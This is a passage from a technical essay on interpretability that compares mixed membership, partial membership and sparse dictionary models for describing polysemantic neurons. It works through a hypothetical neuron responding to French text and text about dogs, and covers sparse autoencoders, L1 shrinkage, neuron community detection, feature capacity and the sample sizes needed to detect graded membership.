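Mixed membership models need a separate factor for each attribute because each attribute draws its own component. The partial membership model doesn't draw components, so pₖ(x) can be the density of the whole activation vector, and the exponent applies to that joint density. If two neurons tend to rise and fall together on French text and on text about dogs, they can also do so in the blend. One can still assume that attributes are independent, as Seri and colleagues did to keep their model tractable.

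The earlier pair of neurons had mean activations of (4, 7) on French text and (6, 2) on text about dogs. If the two components have equal variances, texts with equal memberships in both fall around the midpoint, (5, 4.5). Blending had a similar effect in Gruhl and Erosheva's simulations, where it produced a more continuous cloud instead of nine clusters. Two texts with the same memberships have the same expected activation at every neuron, which fits a network with fixed weights better than drawing a component separately for each neuron does.

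The midpoint is no longer typical if the components have different spreads. Chen, Zare and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Membership Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, plot the blends of two normal components with means (−4, −4) and (6, 6). The first has variances of 4 and 1 in the two attributes, and the second has variances of 1 and 4. At equal memberships, the formula puts the mean at (4, −2), while the midpoint is (1, 1). A data point at that mean resembles the second component in one attribute and the first component in the other.

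In a layer, some neurons could therefore consistently follow French while others followed dogs. Separate draws from a shared membership vector cannot produce this pattern. But the model ties each neuron's preference to how variable that neuron is on each kind of text, and a neuron's weights could make it favour dogs for other reasons.

With a shared covariance matrix, the expected activation vector is π₁μ₁ + … + π_Kμ_K. This is close to factor analysis, which also describes data by weighted sums, except that the weights here cannot be negative and must sum to one. *A Comparison of Mixed and Partial Membership Diagnostic Classification Models* likewise found that its partial membership models of test answers were similar, if not structurally equivalent, to sufficiently complex models with several continuous traits.

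### Partial membership is not uncertainty

Heller and colleagues draw each membership vector from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters aρ₁, …, aρ_K. Here ρₖ is component k's average share, and the concentration a is the sum of the parameters.

As a approaches zero, every membership vector becomes pure, and the model becomes an ordinary mixture with proportions ρ. As a grows without limit, every data point gets the memberships ρ, and the model has a single component with natural parameters Σₖ ρₖθₖ. With equal shares and equal variances, half of the texts would centre on 4 and half on 6 when a is near zero, and all of them would centre on 5 when a is very large. With the same shares, about 87% of memberships lie within 0.05 of 0 or 1 when a is 0.1, every split is equally likely when a is 2, and about 95% of memberships lie between 0.4 and 0.6 when a is 100.

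A partial membership is a property of the data point, but its value can still be uncertain. Suppose the neuron outputs exactly 5, its components have equal variances, and every split between French and dogs was equally likely beforehand. There is then about a 72% chance that the text's membership in dogs is between one quarter and three quarters. If 100 independent neurons with equally well separated components all gave halfway readings, the membership would almost certainly be within 0.1 of one half. An ordinary mixture would still give even odds on French or dogs after all 100 readings, although the readings would be very improbable under either component.

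### What the tests recovered

Heller and colleagues first generated 50 data points from the model itself, each with 32 yes-or-no attributes and memberships in three components. They ran their sampler for 4,000 iterations and discarded the first half. Component labels are arbitrary, so they compared the estimated and true values of the membership shared by each pair of data points. To calculate shared membership, they multiplied the two points' memberships in each component and added up the products. The estimate was within 0.1 of the truth for 60% of pairs, within 0.2 for 84% and within 0.3 for 95%. Since the measure runs from 0 to 1, the sampler recovered the broad pattern but often missed finer differences. The test was easy in one respect, because the data came from the model.

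The second test used 633 votes by 99 US senators in 2001–2002, with the outcome of each vote added as a hundredth voter. Given two components, the model largely separated the parties. About 20% of senators had memberships clearly between the extremes. Lincoln Chafee, a Republican who often voted with the Democrats, and Zell Miller, a conservative Democrat, had memberships near the middle, close to that of the outcome.

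For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary mixture, with the number of components inferred from the data. It confidently put nine of the moderates and the outcome in a new component, rather than expressing the moderates' position as uncertainty between the parties, because hundreds of votes per senator left little doubt about where they stood. It also gave one Democrat, Ernest Hollings, his own component. The partial membership model needed 187 bits on average to encode a senator's votes, against 196 for the mixture, though its worst case was slightly worse, at 422 bits against 412. The average gain was modest, but the partial membership model used only two components, while the mixture used four.

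Later applications are less clear-cut. Seri and colleagues recovered the right number of components in 99 of 100 simulated data sets, and the four components in their football model resembled strikers, full-backs and midfielders, defenders, and goalkeepers. But on WAIC, an estimate of predictive error where lower is better, the best partial membership model scored 33,415, against 20,860 for mixed membership and 21,475 for an ordinary mixture. They argue that the three scores may be on different scales because the models factorise the likelihood differently. Still, all three models assign probabilities to the same counts, so the gap is reason to suspect that partial membership predicts these data less well. A blended Poisson's variance equals its mean, which may be too small for the spread in players' season totals.

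Continuous data raised another difficulty. Gruhl and Erosheva fitted a version with normal components to 13 statistics on 332 basketball players. One component had an impossible average of −179% for the share of a player's baskets that came from a teammate's pass. The model still fitted the data well because no player came close to belonging wholly to that component, but the component was hard to interpret. *Flexible Regularized Estimation in High-Dimensional Mixed Membership Models* (2022) also criticises the normal version as rigid and potentially awkward to interpret.

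### A hybrid with topic models

Chen and colleagues combined blending with the two-level structure of latent Dirichlet allocation. Each document has its own topic proportions, as in the original model. Each word also has its own membership vector, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution centred on those proportions, and the word is drawn from the blend of topics that this vector specifies. As the concentration of the Dirichlet distribution approaches zero, each word belongs to one topic and the model reduces to latent Dirichlet allocation.

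The "words" were small patches of images. In sonar pictures of the sea floor, sand ripples often fade gradually into flat sand. The hybrid and the standard topic model found similar regions, but only the hybrid gave graded memberships to the patches between them. The comparison was by eye, since no correct segmentation existed.

The same structure could describe a text and its tokens. A text might be half French and half English, with much of it about dogs, while the token "chien" is both French and about dogs. The token's activation vector would come from a blend of the two, so the model would not have to assign the token to only one of them. The text's proportions would make some blends more likely than others.

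### Fitting a layer

Every unknown in the partial membership model is continuous, so Heller and colleagues could use hybrid Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the gradient of the log probability. They got reasonable results within tens of seconds on their small data sets. Gruhl and Erosheva ran 80,000 iterations on their data for 332 players. Mixed membership models, by contrast, usually need a discrete draw for every attribute of every data point, which can make sampling much slower.

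Fitting 1,000 components to a million tokens from a layer of 4,096 neurons requires estimating a billion memberships, plus about eight million means and variances if the neurons are independent within each component. Full covariance matrices would add more than eight billion parameters. Even without them, blending the component means for every token takes about 4 × 10¹² multiplications each time the sampler evaluates its gradient, roughly 32 million times as many as for the senators.

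Modern hardware could manage one such evaluation, but a sampler might need too many of them to explore a billion memberships. *The Indian Buffet Process* offers a rough comparison. It develops faster inference for a prior that Heller and colleagues proposed as an extension, under which each data point has nonzero membership in only a few components. Its methods raised the feasible number of observations from a few hundred to 100,000, which is still a tenth of the tokens in this example.

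The gradients that guide the sampler could instead drive gradient descent on small batches of tokens, which is how researchers train the networks themselves. That would probably make fitting a layer feasible, but it would give only a single estimate of each membership, without the sampler's measure of its uncertainty.

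## Sparse dictionary learning: a sum of features with free strengths

Memberships have to sum to one, so a text that gains membership in dogs must lose some in French. Sparse dictionary learning drops this rule. It describes a layer's activations as a sum of features whose strengths don't limit each other. A French text about dogs can have both the French feature and the dog feature as strongly as texts that have only one of them.

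### The dictionary model

For one input, the model is

x = b + Da + noise = b + a₁d₁ + … + a_q d_q + noise

The vector x lists the activations of the layer's m neurons, and b is a constant baseline. The q columns of the dictionary matrix D, d₁ to d_q, are directions in activation space. The coefficients a₁ to a_q give the strength of each direction on this input, and nearly all of them are zero. This is the additive model h = Wf with a baseline and noise, except that D and a are estimated from data, whereas W and f stood for the network's own features. Doubling a direction and halving its coefficient leaves their product unchanged, so researchers usually fix the length of every direction at one.

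In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the sum with a language model predicting the word "burglary" from a muddy footprint and a broken window. The activation vector just before the missing word contains a direction for each clue, scaled by how much that clue contributes. They assume that coefficients are never negative, because the opposite of a feature's direction would often stand for a different or contradictory concept. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume in addition that each feature corresponds to a concept people can interpret, which the equation does not guarantee.

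Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied this model to patches of natural images in 1996, in work known as sparse coding. Other researchers later decomposed word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, and one group used latent Dirichlet allocation for the same purpose. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) traces this history and credits Sharkey and colleagues with the focus on sparse autoencoders. The paper's experiments decomposed a 512-neuron layer of a small language model into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 directions. Shi and colleagues list much larger dictionaries built since then, one with 16 million directions for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which were ever in use. Researchers choose these sizes, so they are not counts of the network's features.

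### Two features in one dimension

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, many lists of coefficients give the same activations. The earlier example of two on-or-off features that share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, shows why sparsity helps. The dictionary's two directions are +1 and −1. If h is 1, the coefficients (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) all reproduce it. Of these, only (1, 0) uses a single direction, and it is the right answer.

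If h is 0, the sparsest answer is (0, 0). As before, this is wrong only when both features are on, which has probability p² if each is on independently with probability p. The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so the share of it that ReLU(h) explains is

R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 99% when p is 1%, 89% when p is 10%, and zero when p is 50%.

The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. When only the first feature is on, the estimate is about one half instead of 1, and when only the second is on, it is about minus one half instead of 0. These errors become rarer as the features do, but the variance of f₁ shrinks just as fast, so the linear estimate explains half the variance at every p. The ReLU does better because it discards the negative values that the second feature causes.

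The network could avoid the problem by storing the first feature and dropping the second. Shi and colleagues compare the total squared error, which is p if the network drops a feature and 2p² if the two share the dimension. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 1% it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

Their next example fits three features into two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on with strength t, measuring the activation along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. If all three are on equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is on, so no readout could distinguish the two cases.

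Larger layers have the same trade-off. A linear readout needs a number of neurons that grows nearly as k² to recover every combination of k active features. Sparse optimisation can recover them with a number that grows roughly in proportion to k, if the directions are suitable. Older methods such as principal component analysis do not help, because they return at most m directions for m neurons.

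### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Finding the sparsest coefficients exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one quick calculation. Its encoder computes a coefficient for each latent:

aⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·(x − b) + cⱼ)

It subtracts the baseline, takes a weighted sum of the activations with weights eⱼ, and adds a constant cⱼ. If the constant is negative, it acts as a threshold, so a weak match caused by interference gives a coefficient of zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the coefficients:

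x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + … + a_q d_q

Training adjusts the directions, encoder weights and constants together to reduce the loss, averaged over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_q)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how strongly it favours small coefficients. The three ways of writing h = 1 have penalties of λ, 3λ and 5λ, so the L1 term selects (1, 0). The penalty would have no effect on a membership vector, whose entries add up to one. One can still derive a loss of this kind from a topic model.

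The encoder weights eⱼ need not match the direction dⱼ, because the encoder has to detect a feature without confusing it with its neighbours, while the decoder has to reproduce what the feature adds to the activations. Bricken and colleagues found latents for different kinds of base64 text (data written as characters) whose directions were similar but whose encoder weights were less so. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way.

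Bricken and colleagues preferred this approximation to a stronger solver because it could handle their eight billion activation vectors and because a stronger solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access. The second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers repeated it without testing it.

A TopK autoencoder controls sparsity directly by keeping the k largest encoder outputs and setting the rest to zero, so its loss has no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed this form for language models in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses such autoencoders on GPT-2, with about 32,000 latents for 768 dimensions. At most 32 latents, about one in a thousand, are active on any token.

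A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, regardless of how much information the token carries. Two variants relax this: BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Large dictionaries also suffer from dead latents, which stop activating on any input. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents can die without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues cut this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, partly by training dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error.

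### Why the L1 penalty shrinks coefficients

The L1 penalty does more than select latents. It also makes the active ones too weak. Suppose that only one feature is present, its true strength is g, and the autoencoder has learned its direction perfectly. The loss is then

(g − a)² + λa

which is smallest at a = g − λ/2. If g is 6 and λ is 1, the learned coefficient is 5.5. Lowering the coefficient by a small amount δ adds only δ² to the reconstruction error but saves λδ in penalty, so some reduction always pays. A feature with a strength below λ/2 disappears altogether.

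*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this result and points out that lasso regression, which uses the same penalty, has the same bias. It also measures the effect in Pythia-70m, where the reconstructed vectors in five of the six layers were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the originals. The derivation does not fully explain this pattern. It implies that the loss of strength should not depend on how often a feature occurs, but latents that were active more often needed a larger correction.

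TopK does not penalise the size of a coefficient, so it avoids this pressure to shrink coefficients, which is why *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses it to study reasoning models. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues instead introduced the Gated SAE, which separates the decision to use a latent from the estimate of its strength and penalises only the decision. The Gated SAE reconstructed activations better, but according to Shi and colleagues, most of the gain came from better directions and only a small part from removing shrinkage.

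### One neuron as a sum of contributions

A dictionary describes a whole layer, but one row of it gives an account of a single neuron:

xᵢ = bᵢ + a₁Dᵢ₁ + … + a_q Dᵢ_q + error

The decoder weight Dᵢⱼ is how much one unit of latent j changes neuron i. The coefficients vary from text to text, but all neurons share them. Each neuron has its own weights, which stay the same across texts. A polysemantic neuron has sizeable weights for several unrelated latents.

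It is tempting to treat the terms of this sum as shares of the activation. Negative weights show why that fails. Take a French poem about dogs and a neuron with a baseline of zero:

| Latent | Coefficient | Decoder weight | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Dogs | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Poetry | 14 | −0.5 | −7 |

The activation is 4 + 6 − 7 = 3. As shares of 3, the contributions are 133%, 200% and −233%. They add up to 100%, but none is a part of a whole. Ignoring the signs gives shares of 24%, 35% and 41%, which makes poetry's share the largest even though poetry reduces the activation. If the poetry coefficient rose to 20, the activation would be zero and there would be no total to divide into shares, although all three features would be strongly present.

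Negative weights are not rare. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Its three largest weights were all negative, and 27 of its neuron weights had a magnitude of at least 0.1. The neuron activations were measured after a ReLU, so they could not fall below zero, and a negative contribution could only offset a positive baseline or positive contributions from other latents. Only one neuron in the layer had Arabic text among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them, so a search through the neurons would have missed the feature.

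Experiments can test these contributions. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's whole contribution, aⱼdⱼ, from the layer and ran the rest of the model, which became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. Subtracting only aⱼDᵢⱼ from neuron i would test the latent's effect through that neuron alone.

### Three predictions for a French text about dogs

The hypothetical neuron from the earlier sections has a mean activation of 4 on French text and 6 on text about dogs. Suppose that its baseline is zero and that a text has both features at full strength. A membership model cannot represent that directly, so the closest it can come is a membership of one half in each. With equal variances, the predictions are:

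| Model | How French and dogs combine | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---:|
| Mixed membership | A draw picks one of them | about 4 or about 6 |
| Partial membership | One distribution lies between them | about 5 |
| Dictionary | Their contributions add | about 10 |

The dictionary's prediction rests on the additive model of a layer, a property that Elhage and colleagues call linearity. It also depends heavily on the baseline. If the neuron outputs b on text with neither feature, French adds 4 − b and dogs add 6 − b, so the prediction for both is

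b + (4 − b) + (6 − b) = 10 − b

If the baseline is 5, French lowers the activation by 1 and dogs raise it by 1, so the dictionary predicts 5 for a French text about dogs. Partial membership also predicts 5. Testing the models therefore requires texts with neither feature.

An experimenter could get them by collecting English passages about dogs and about trains, then translating them all into French. The English passages about trains have neither feature, the English passages about dogs and the French passages about trains have one each, and the French passages about dogs have both. The experimenter should choose a neuron whose activation French and dogs each raise above its baseline. The sum then exceeds 6, while the means under both membership models stay between 4 and 6.

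Averages could not distinguish the two membership models, so the experimenter would again need to plot individual activations, using tokens chosen the same way in every passage. A single peak near 10 − b would favour the dictionary, a single peak near 5 would favour partial membership, and two peaks, near 4 and 6, would favour mixed membership.

The neuron's ReLU could distort the result. Suppose that before the ReLU the neuron has a constant of −3, to which French adds 7 and dogs add 9. Its outputs are 4 on French text, 6 on text about dogs and 0 on text with neither, so the additive prediction for French text about dogs is 10. The actual output is 13, because the ReLU turned the −3 on text with neither into 0. Recording the weighted sum before the ReLU would show that the features add.

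A clear failure of the additive prediction would count only against the simpler dictionary, in which French and dogs have one latent each, and not against dictionaries in general. If the activation came out at 8, for example, adding a third latent for French texts about dogs, with a contribution of −2, would restore the fit.

The closest published experiments used image networks. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) compared each unit's response to a pair of objects with the sum of its responses to the objects shown alone. Across units, the slope would be 0.5 if responses averaged and 1 if they added. In a late layer of VGG-16, it was 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for three objects, for which averaging would give 0.33. *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain* (Mocz, Jeong and colleagues,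 2023) found slopes such as 0.53, 0.58 and 0.66 in the higher layers of other networks, although individual units in some layers did not follow the average pattern closely.

A large baseline can produce these slopes even without blending. If a unit has a baseline of 5 and each object adds 0.5, it outputs 5.5 for either object and 6 for the pair. The objects' effects add, yet 6 is only 0.55 times the sum of the single responses. Jacob and colleagues saw an extreme case in an untrained network, where every image produced nearly the same activations and the slope was exactly 0.5.

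Studies of biological neurons have gone further by examining the whole distribution of responses. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* tested whether cells in monkeys that saw two stimuli at once switched between the stimuli or averaged them, and found that most cells responded mainly to one stimulus at a time. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* shows example cells whose response distributions for a pair tended to have two peaks, each near the cell's response to one of the stimuli alone. Those cells can respond differently when the same pair appears again, which an artificial network without added randomness cannot do.

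## Three ways to give a neuron partial feature memberships

A membership vector divides something into shares, such as 60% French and 40% dogs. That something could be a text, a neuron or a single activation, and anyone building a model has to choose which. Each choice turns the same recorded activations into a different data set, and the percentages can differ.

### Shares of a text

The earlier examples treated each text as a data point and the layer's neurons as its attributes, so the memberships belonged to the text. Under mixed membership, if a text is 60% French and 40% dog, about 60 of every 100 neurons are at their French level. Under partial membership with equal variances, every neuron is 40% of the way from its French level to its dog level.

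These percentages don't describe any particular neuron. If a neuron is polysemantic, more than one component makes it active. One can still derive shares for the neuron. Suppose latent Dirichlet allocation treats each text as a document and each active neuron as a word in it. If the French topic gives a neuron a probability of 0.003, the dog topic gives it 0.002, and the two topics are equally common, then by Bayes' rule, the French topic accounts for 60% of the neuron's appearances. This is an average over the whole collection. In a purely French text, the share would be 100%.

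Billings (2018), in *Categorical Mixture Models on VGGNet activations*, fitted this model to a real network. The project, written for a Cambridge course, used about 16,000 restaurant photos from Yelp and the image classifier VGGNet. Billings treated each photo as a document and each unit in a late convolutional layer as a word, which occurred in the document if the unit's activation exceeded 100. One of the four topics consisted almost entirely of food photos (5,095 of 5,147), and another combined photos taken inside and outside restaurants. Nearly all the drink photos (552 of 566) fell under a single topic, but food photos outnumbered them there by three to one.

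The topics roughly matched photo labels the model had never seen, so units that are active together carry some shared meaning. But the topics were hard to interpret. Two of the four mostly covered food, and Billings could not tell how they differed without looking at sample photos, because the "words" were unlabelled units. The results also depended heavily on the threshold. When any positive activation counted, even a topic's top units had weights close to zero.

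Most topics became easy to name once Billings replaced the units with the names of objects the classifier recognised, such as "burrito" and "ice cream". *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) also avoids raw neurons, by running topic models on sparse autoencoder latents, which can be described in words. Both projects aim to sort documents or photos rather than split individual neurons.

### Shares of a neuron

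To give the neuron a membership vector of its own, swap the roles. The neuron becomes the document, and the texts that activate it become the words. Each component k is then a distribution pₖ over texts. If neuron i has memberships πᵢ₁ to πᵢ_K, the probability that one of its activations falls on text t is

P(t | neuron i) = πᵢ₁p₁(t) + … + πᵢ_K p_K(t)

Most people would probably take "60% French" to mean that the French component accounts for 60% of the neuron's activations. This percentage depends heavily on the collection of texts. Suppose a neuron is active on 3% of French texts and 2% of texts about dogs. In a collection with 10,000 of each, it is active on 300 French texts and 200 dog texts, so it is 60% French. If the collection had 30,000 dog texts instead, the neuron would be active on 600 of them and would be only 33% French.

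The count also leaves out the strength of the activations. If they average 4 on French text and 6 on text about dogs, weighting the 300 and 200 activations by strength gives a total of 1,200 for each, so the neuron is 50% French. The shares don't show how often the neuron is active either. Another neuron that is active on 30% of French texts and 20% of dog texts would have the same memberships. French texts about dogs are a further problem because the model has to assign each activation to one component or the other.

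*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) gives each of the 1.1 million neurons in the language model Qwen3.8-27B a share for language, a share for topic and a share for "archetype", meaning a pattern of relations such as a tipping point or winner-takes-all. Few neurons belong almost entirely to one category. One of the more specialised neurons responds mostly to tipping points and a little to subjects where they are common, such as ecology and thermodynamics.

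These look like memberships, but Nordfors does not say how he computed them, so they could be probabilities, shares of activation or something else. His evidence concerns large sets of neurons. Zeroing the 40,000 to 53,000 neurons of one archetype usually made the model name a different pattern, though it still identified the topic. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not change its answers.

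In one of the examples, the model evidently lost more than one pattern. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, it described a passage on ecosystem collapse as confident nonsense full of invented terms and gave its subject as "Ecological Nonsense", which Nordfors's scoring counts as keeping the topic. Silencing whole neurons also can't check the shares of any single neuron. A more direct test would be to silence equally active groups of neurons with different archetype shares. If the shares are right, silencing the groups with larger shares should affect the named pattern more.

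### Neurons as nodes in a network

Neurons can also get memberships from their links to each other. In the mixed membership blockmodel of Airoldi and colleagues, each node draws a group separately for each pairing. If the nodes are neurons, a link could be a large weight between two of them or a tendency to be active together. A neuron with 60% membership in a French group would act as a member of that group in about 60% of its pairings. The model uses only the links, so an analyst would have to look at the texts to learn that the group relates to French.

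There appears to be no published fit of this blockmodel, or of the grade of membership model, to the neurons of an artificial network. The nearest equivalent, *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017), uses hard membership. It fitted a probability model that groups the units of a layer by their connections. Units in the same layer are not connected to each other, so the model puts two units in one community if they tend to connect to the same units in the layers before and after. The model estimates each unit's probability of belonging to each community, and the researchers then assigned the unit to the most probable one. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), by the same researchers, distinguished positive from negative weights but still assigned each unit to one community.

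A probability of 0.6 in this model expresses uncertainty about which community a unit belongs to, rather than partial membership. Suppose units in a French community get 90% of their incoming connections from French units in the previous layer and 10% from dog units, while units in a dog community have the reverse pattern. If the communities are equally large, a unit with 60 connections from French units and 40 from dog units is 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, times as likely to belong to the French community as to the dog community. Under mixed membership, its French membership π would be about 0.625, because that makes the expected share of French connections, 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), equal to 0.6.

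Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, give neurons graded shares without using a probability model. They studied small image classifiers and linked neurons that were often more active than usual on the same images. A neuron's "belonging coefficient" for a community is the total weight of its links to that community, divided by the total weight of its links to all communities. If its links to French neurons add up to 6 and its links to dog neurons add up to 4, the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4. The coefficients describe which neurons it tends to be active with, but they would stay the same if every link were ten times weaker.

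*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) uses the graded blockmodel to sort regions of the mouse cortex into overlapping communities, linking two regions when their activity is highly correlated. The same procedure could sort the neurons in a neural network layer, since their correlations are easy to measure.

### A feature's share of a dimension

Research on superposition has a fraction of its own that is easy to mistake for a membership. Feature capacity, as Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it, is the fraction of a dimension that a layer allocates to a feature. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

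Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including feature i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and any overlap lowers it.

For the three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier example, each inner product with another direction is −½, so

Cᵢ = 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔

The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, which is the largest total possible. Two features that share one dimension in opposite directions have a capacity of ½ each. If features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity is also the share of its variance that a readout along its own direction can explain. This is why the best linear estimate in the two-feature example explained exactly half the variance.

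Capacity divides a layer's dimensions among features, whereas a membership vector divides one text or one neuron among components. The rotated features from the first section illustrate the difference. Their two directions are perpendicular, so both features have a capacity of 1, even though each neuron gives them equal weight and would naturally be called half one and half the other.

The two kinds of share coincide only in special cases. If the layer has a single neuron, the formula reduces to

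Cᵢ = wᵢ² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

and the capacities add up to one, as memberships do. If French adds 4 to the neuron's activation and dogs add 6, their capacities are 16/52 and 36/52, or 31% and 69%. Squaring the weights gives dogs a larger share than the 60% that the raw contributions would suggest.

Capacities don't vary from text to text either, because they depend only on the network's weights. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, training allocates capacity according to how much each feature affects the loss. With six equally important features and three neurons, each feature gets half a dimension if the features are sparse enough. If one feature becomes more important, its capacity rises. In the limit of extreme sparsity, it gets a whole dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others. French could therefore have a capacity of 60% because the network uses French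 often, even if no text or neuron is 60% French in any other sense.

### A single activation as a blend

The shares can also describe one number, the neuron's activation on one text. Dharmawan and Chin (2026), in *When Is Membership Graded?*, study a model of this kind, the graded Gaussian mixture:

X = U·Y₁ + (1 − U)·Y₂

Here X would be the activation. Y₁ is a draw from the normal distribution for French text, Y₂ is an independent draw from the one for text about dogs, and U is the text's membership in French. U follows a Beta distribution across texts, which is a Dirichlet distribution with two components.

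Take the hypothetical neuron with means of 4 and 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On a text that is 60% French, the expected activation is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6, or 4.8. The partial membership model and the mixed membership model have the same average, but the three models disagree about the variance:

| Model | Variance at 60% French |
|---|---:|
| Graded Gaussian mixture | 0.13 |
| Partial membership | 0.25 |
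| Mixed membership | 1.21 |

The graded Gaussian mixture has the lowest variance because it averages two independent draws, whose variation partly cancels. Under this model, the neuron's activation would vary less on mixed texts than on pure ones, and there is no apparent reason to expect that in a trained network.

The model leaves out the rest of the layer, so it does not link a text's membership at this neuron to its membership at any other neuron. Like the other membership models, it keeps the average activation between 4 and 6, so it cannot account for additive effects.

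Even when the model is right, one activation gives little information about U. An activation of 4.8 could come from a text that is 60% French or from a purely French text whose activation is 1.6 standard deviations above average. Evidence for graded membership has to come from the distribution of many activations.

### How many activations it takes

Dharmawan and Chin prove that this distribution determines all the model's parameters, apart from which component comes first. The proof uses the average of e^(zX), where a larger z gives more weight to high activations. Call this average M(z). If both components have the same variance, then as z grows,

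log M(z) ≈ ½σ²z² + μz − 2b log z + further terms

where σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of the component with the higher mean, here dogs. The parameter b controls how rare nearly pure dog texts are. The terms grow at different rates, so one can read off σ first, then μ, then b, and the remaining parameters from the smaller terms. But each step requires z to go to infinity, which means that the information comes from the far tail, where a sample has very few activations.

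Hard membership can look almost the same as graded membership in the middle of the distribution. Dharmawan and Chin construct an ordinary mixture of two normal distributions that has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis as the graded model, and differs only from the sixth cumulant (a measure of shape related to the sixth moment) onwards. They derive a sample size below which no test can reliably distinguish the two models. Below that size, the probability of mistaking graded data for hard data and the probability of the reverse error add up to at least one half for any test, compared with one for random guessing.

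The size depends on the half-separation, which is half the distance between the component means, measured in standard deviations. It also depends on the concentration, the sum of the two Beta parameters, which is high when most texts have similar memberships. The table applies their results for a half-separation of 3 to a neuron with means of 4 and 6, whose standard deviation would have to be one third. The last column gives the range in which a total error of 5% becomes possible if this look-alike is the only alternative.

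| Concentration | Texts between 25% and 75% French | Means of the hard look-alike | Certified minimum sample | Sample for 5% total error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33% | 4.36 and 5.64 | 136 | 1,200–3,300 |
| 3 | 61% | 4.62 and 5.38 | 2,605 | 23,000–63,000 |
| 6 | 79% | 4.78 and 5.22 | 77,025 | 690,000–1.8 million |

Over this range, it takes more data to show that memberships are graded when they are more graded. The look-alike has no in-between texts, but it fits the data because its two components are closer together and wider. Someone who accepted it would wrongly conclude that every text is wholly French or wholly about dogs, and would also misestimate the neuron's typical response to each kind of text.

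The certified minimum is much lower when separation is greater. It is 687 at a half-separation of 6 and a concentration of 6, but at least 14,000 in every case Dharmawan and Chin computed with a half-separation of 1.5 or below. The neuron in the earlier sections, with its standard deviation of 0.5, has a half-separation of 2.

With too little data, the prior determines the result. Dharmawan and Chin simulated 100 data sets with graded membership, each with 2,000 observations, a half-separation of 3 and a concentration of 3 or 6. They computed the posterior under the default priors of BayesFMMM, a published package for models of this type. Under these priors, the expected concentration is about 0.1, which is nearly hard membership. The posterior favoured hard membership for all 100 data sets, and every 95% interval excluded the true concentration. Under a weaker prior, the posterior did not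 favour hard membership for any data set, but the upper limits of the intervals for the concentration ranged from 5.5 to 907.

The package's own sampler was instead sensitive to its starting point. It settled on two components with almost the same mean when started from its default values, but stayed much closer to the truth, at least at first, when started from the true values. The intervals for the half-separation from the two starting points did not overlap in any of the 30 comparisons. A researcher who ran the package only once could therefore report either result with apparent confidence.

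### Activations from a real network

Dharmawan and Chin worked with simulated data, so applying their results to neural networks is an inference. The sample sizes in the table seem much easier to reach with neural networks, since Bricken and colleagues' eight billion activation vectors are over 4,000 times the largest of them. Tokens from the same text are not independent, which makes the effective sample smaller, but a researcher can usually collect more data.

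More data corrects a bad prior only slowly. At a concentration of 6, the default priors still excluded the true value with a million observations. More data also reveals little more of the tail. Dharmawan and Chin estimate that a sample of n observations shows M(z) only up to a z of about √(log n), when X is measured in standard deviations. Going from a million activations to a billion raises that limit from 3.7 to 4.6.

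The assumption that each component is exactly normal is a bigger problem. The probability of any range of activations differs between the graded model and its hard look-alike by less than one percentage point at a concentration of 3, and by less than 0.2 points at 6. Both limits follow from the certified sample sizes. Real activations are not that close to normal. Haider and colleagues called activations roughly normal based on a test that allowed cumulative probabilities to be off by up to ten percentage points. A deviation far too small to fail this test could make hard membership look graded, or graded membership look hard.

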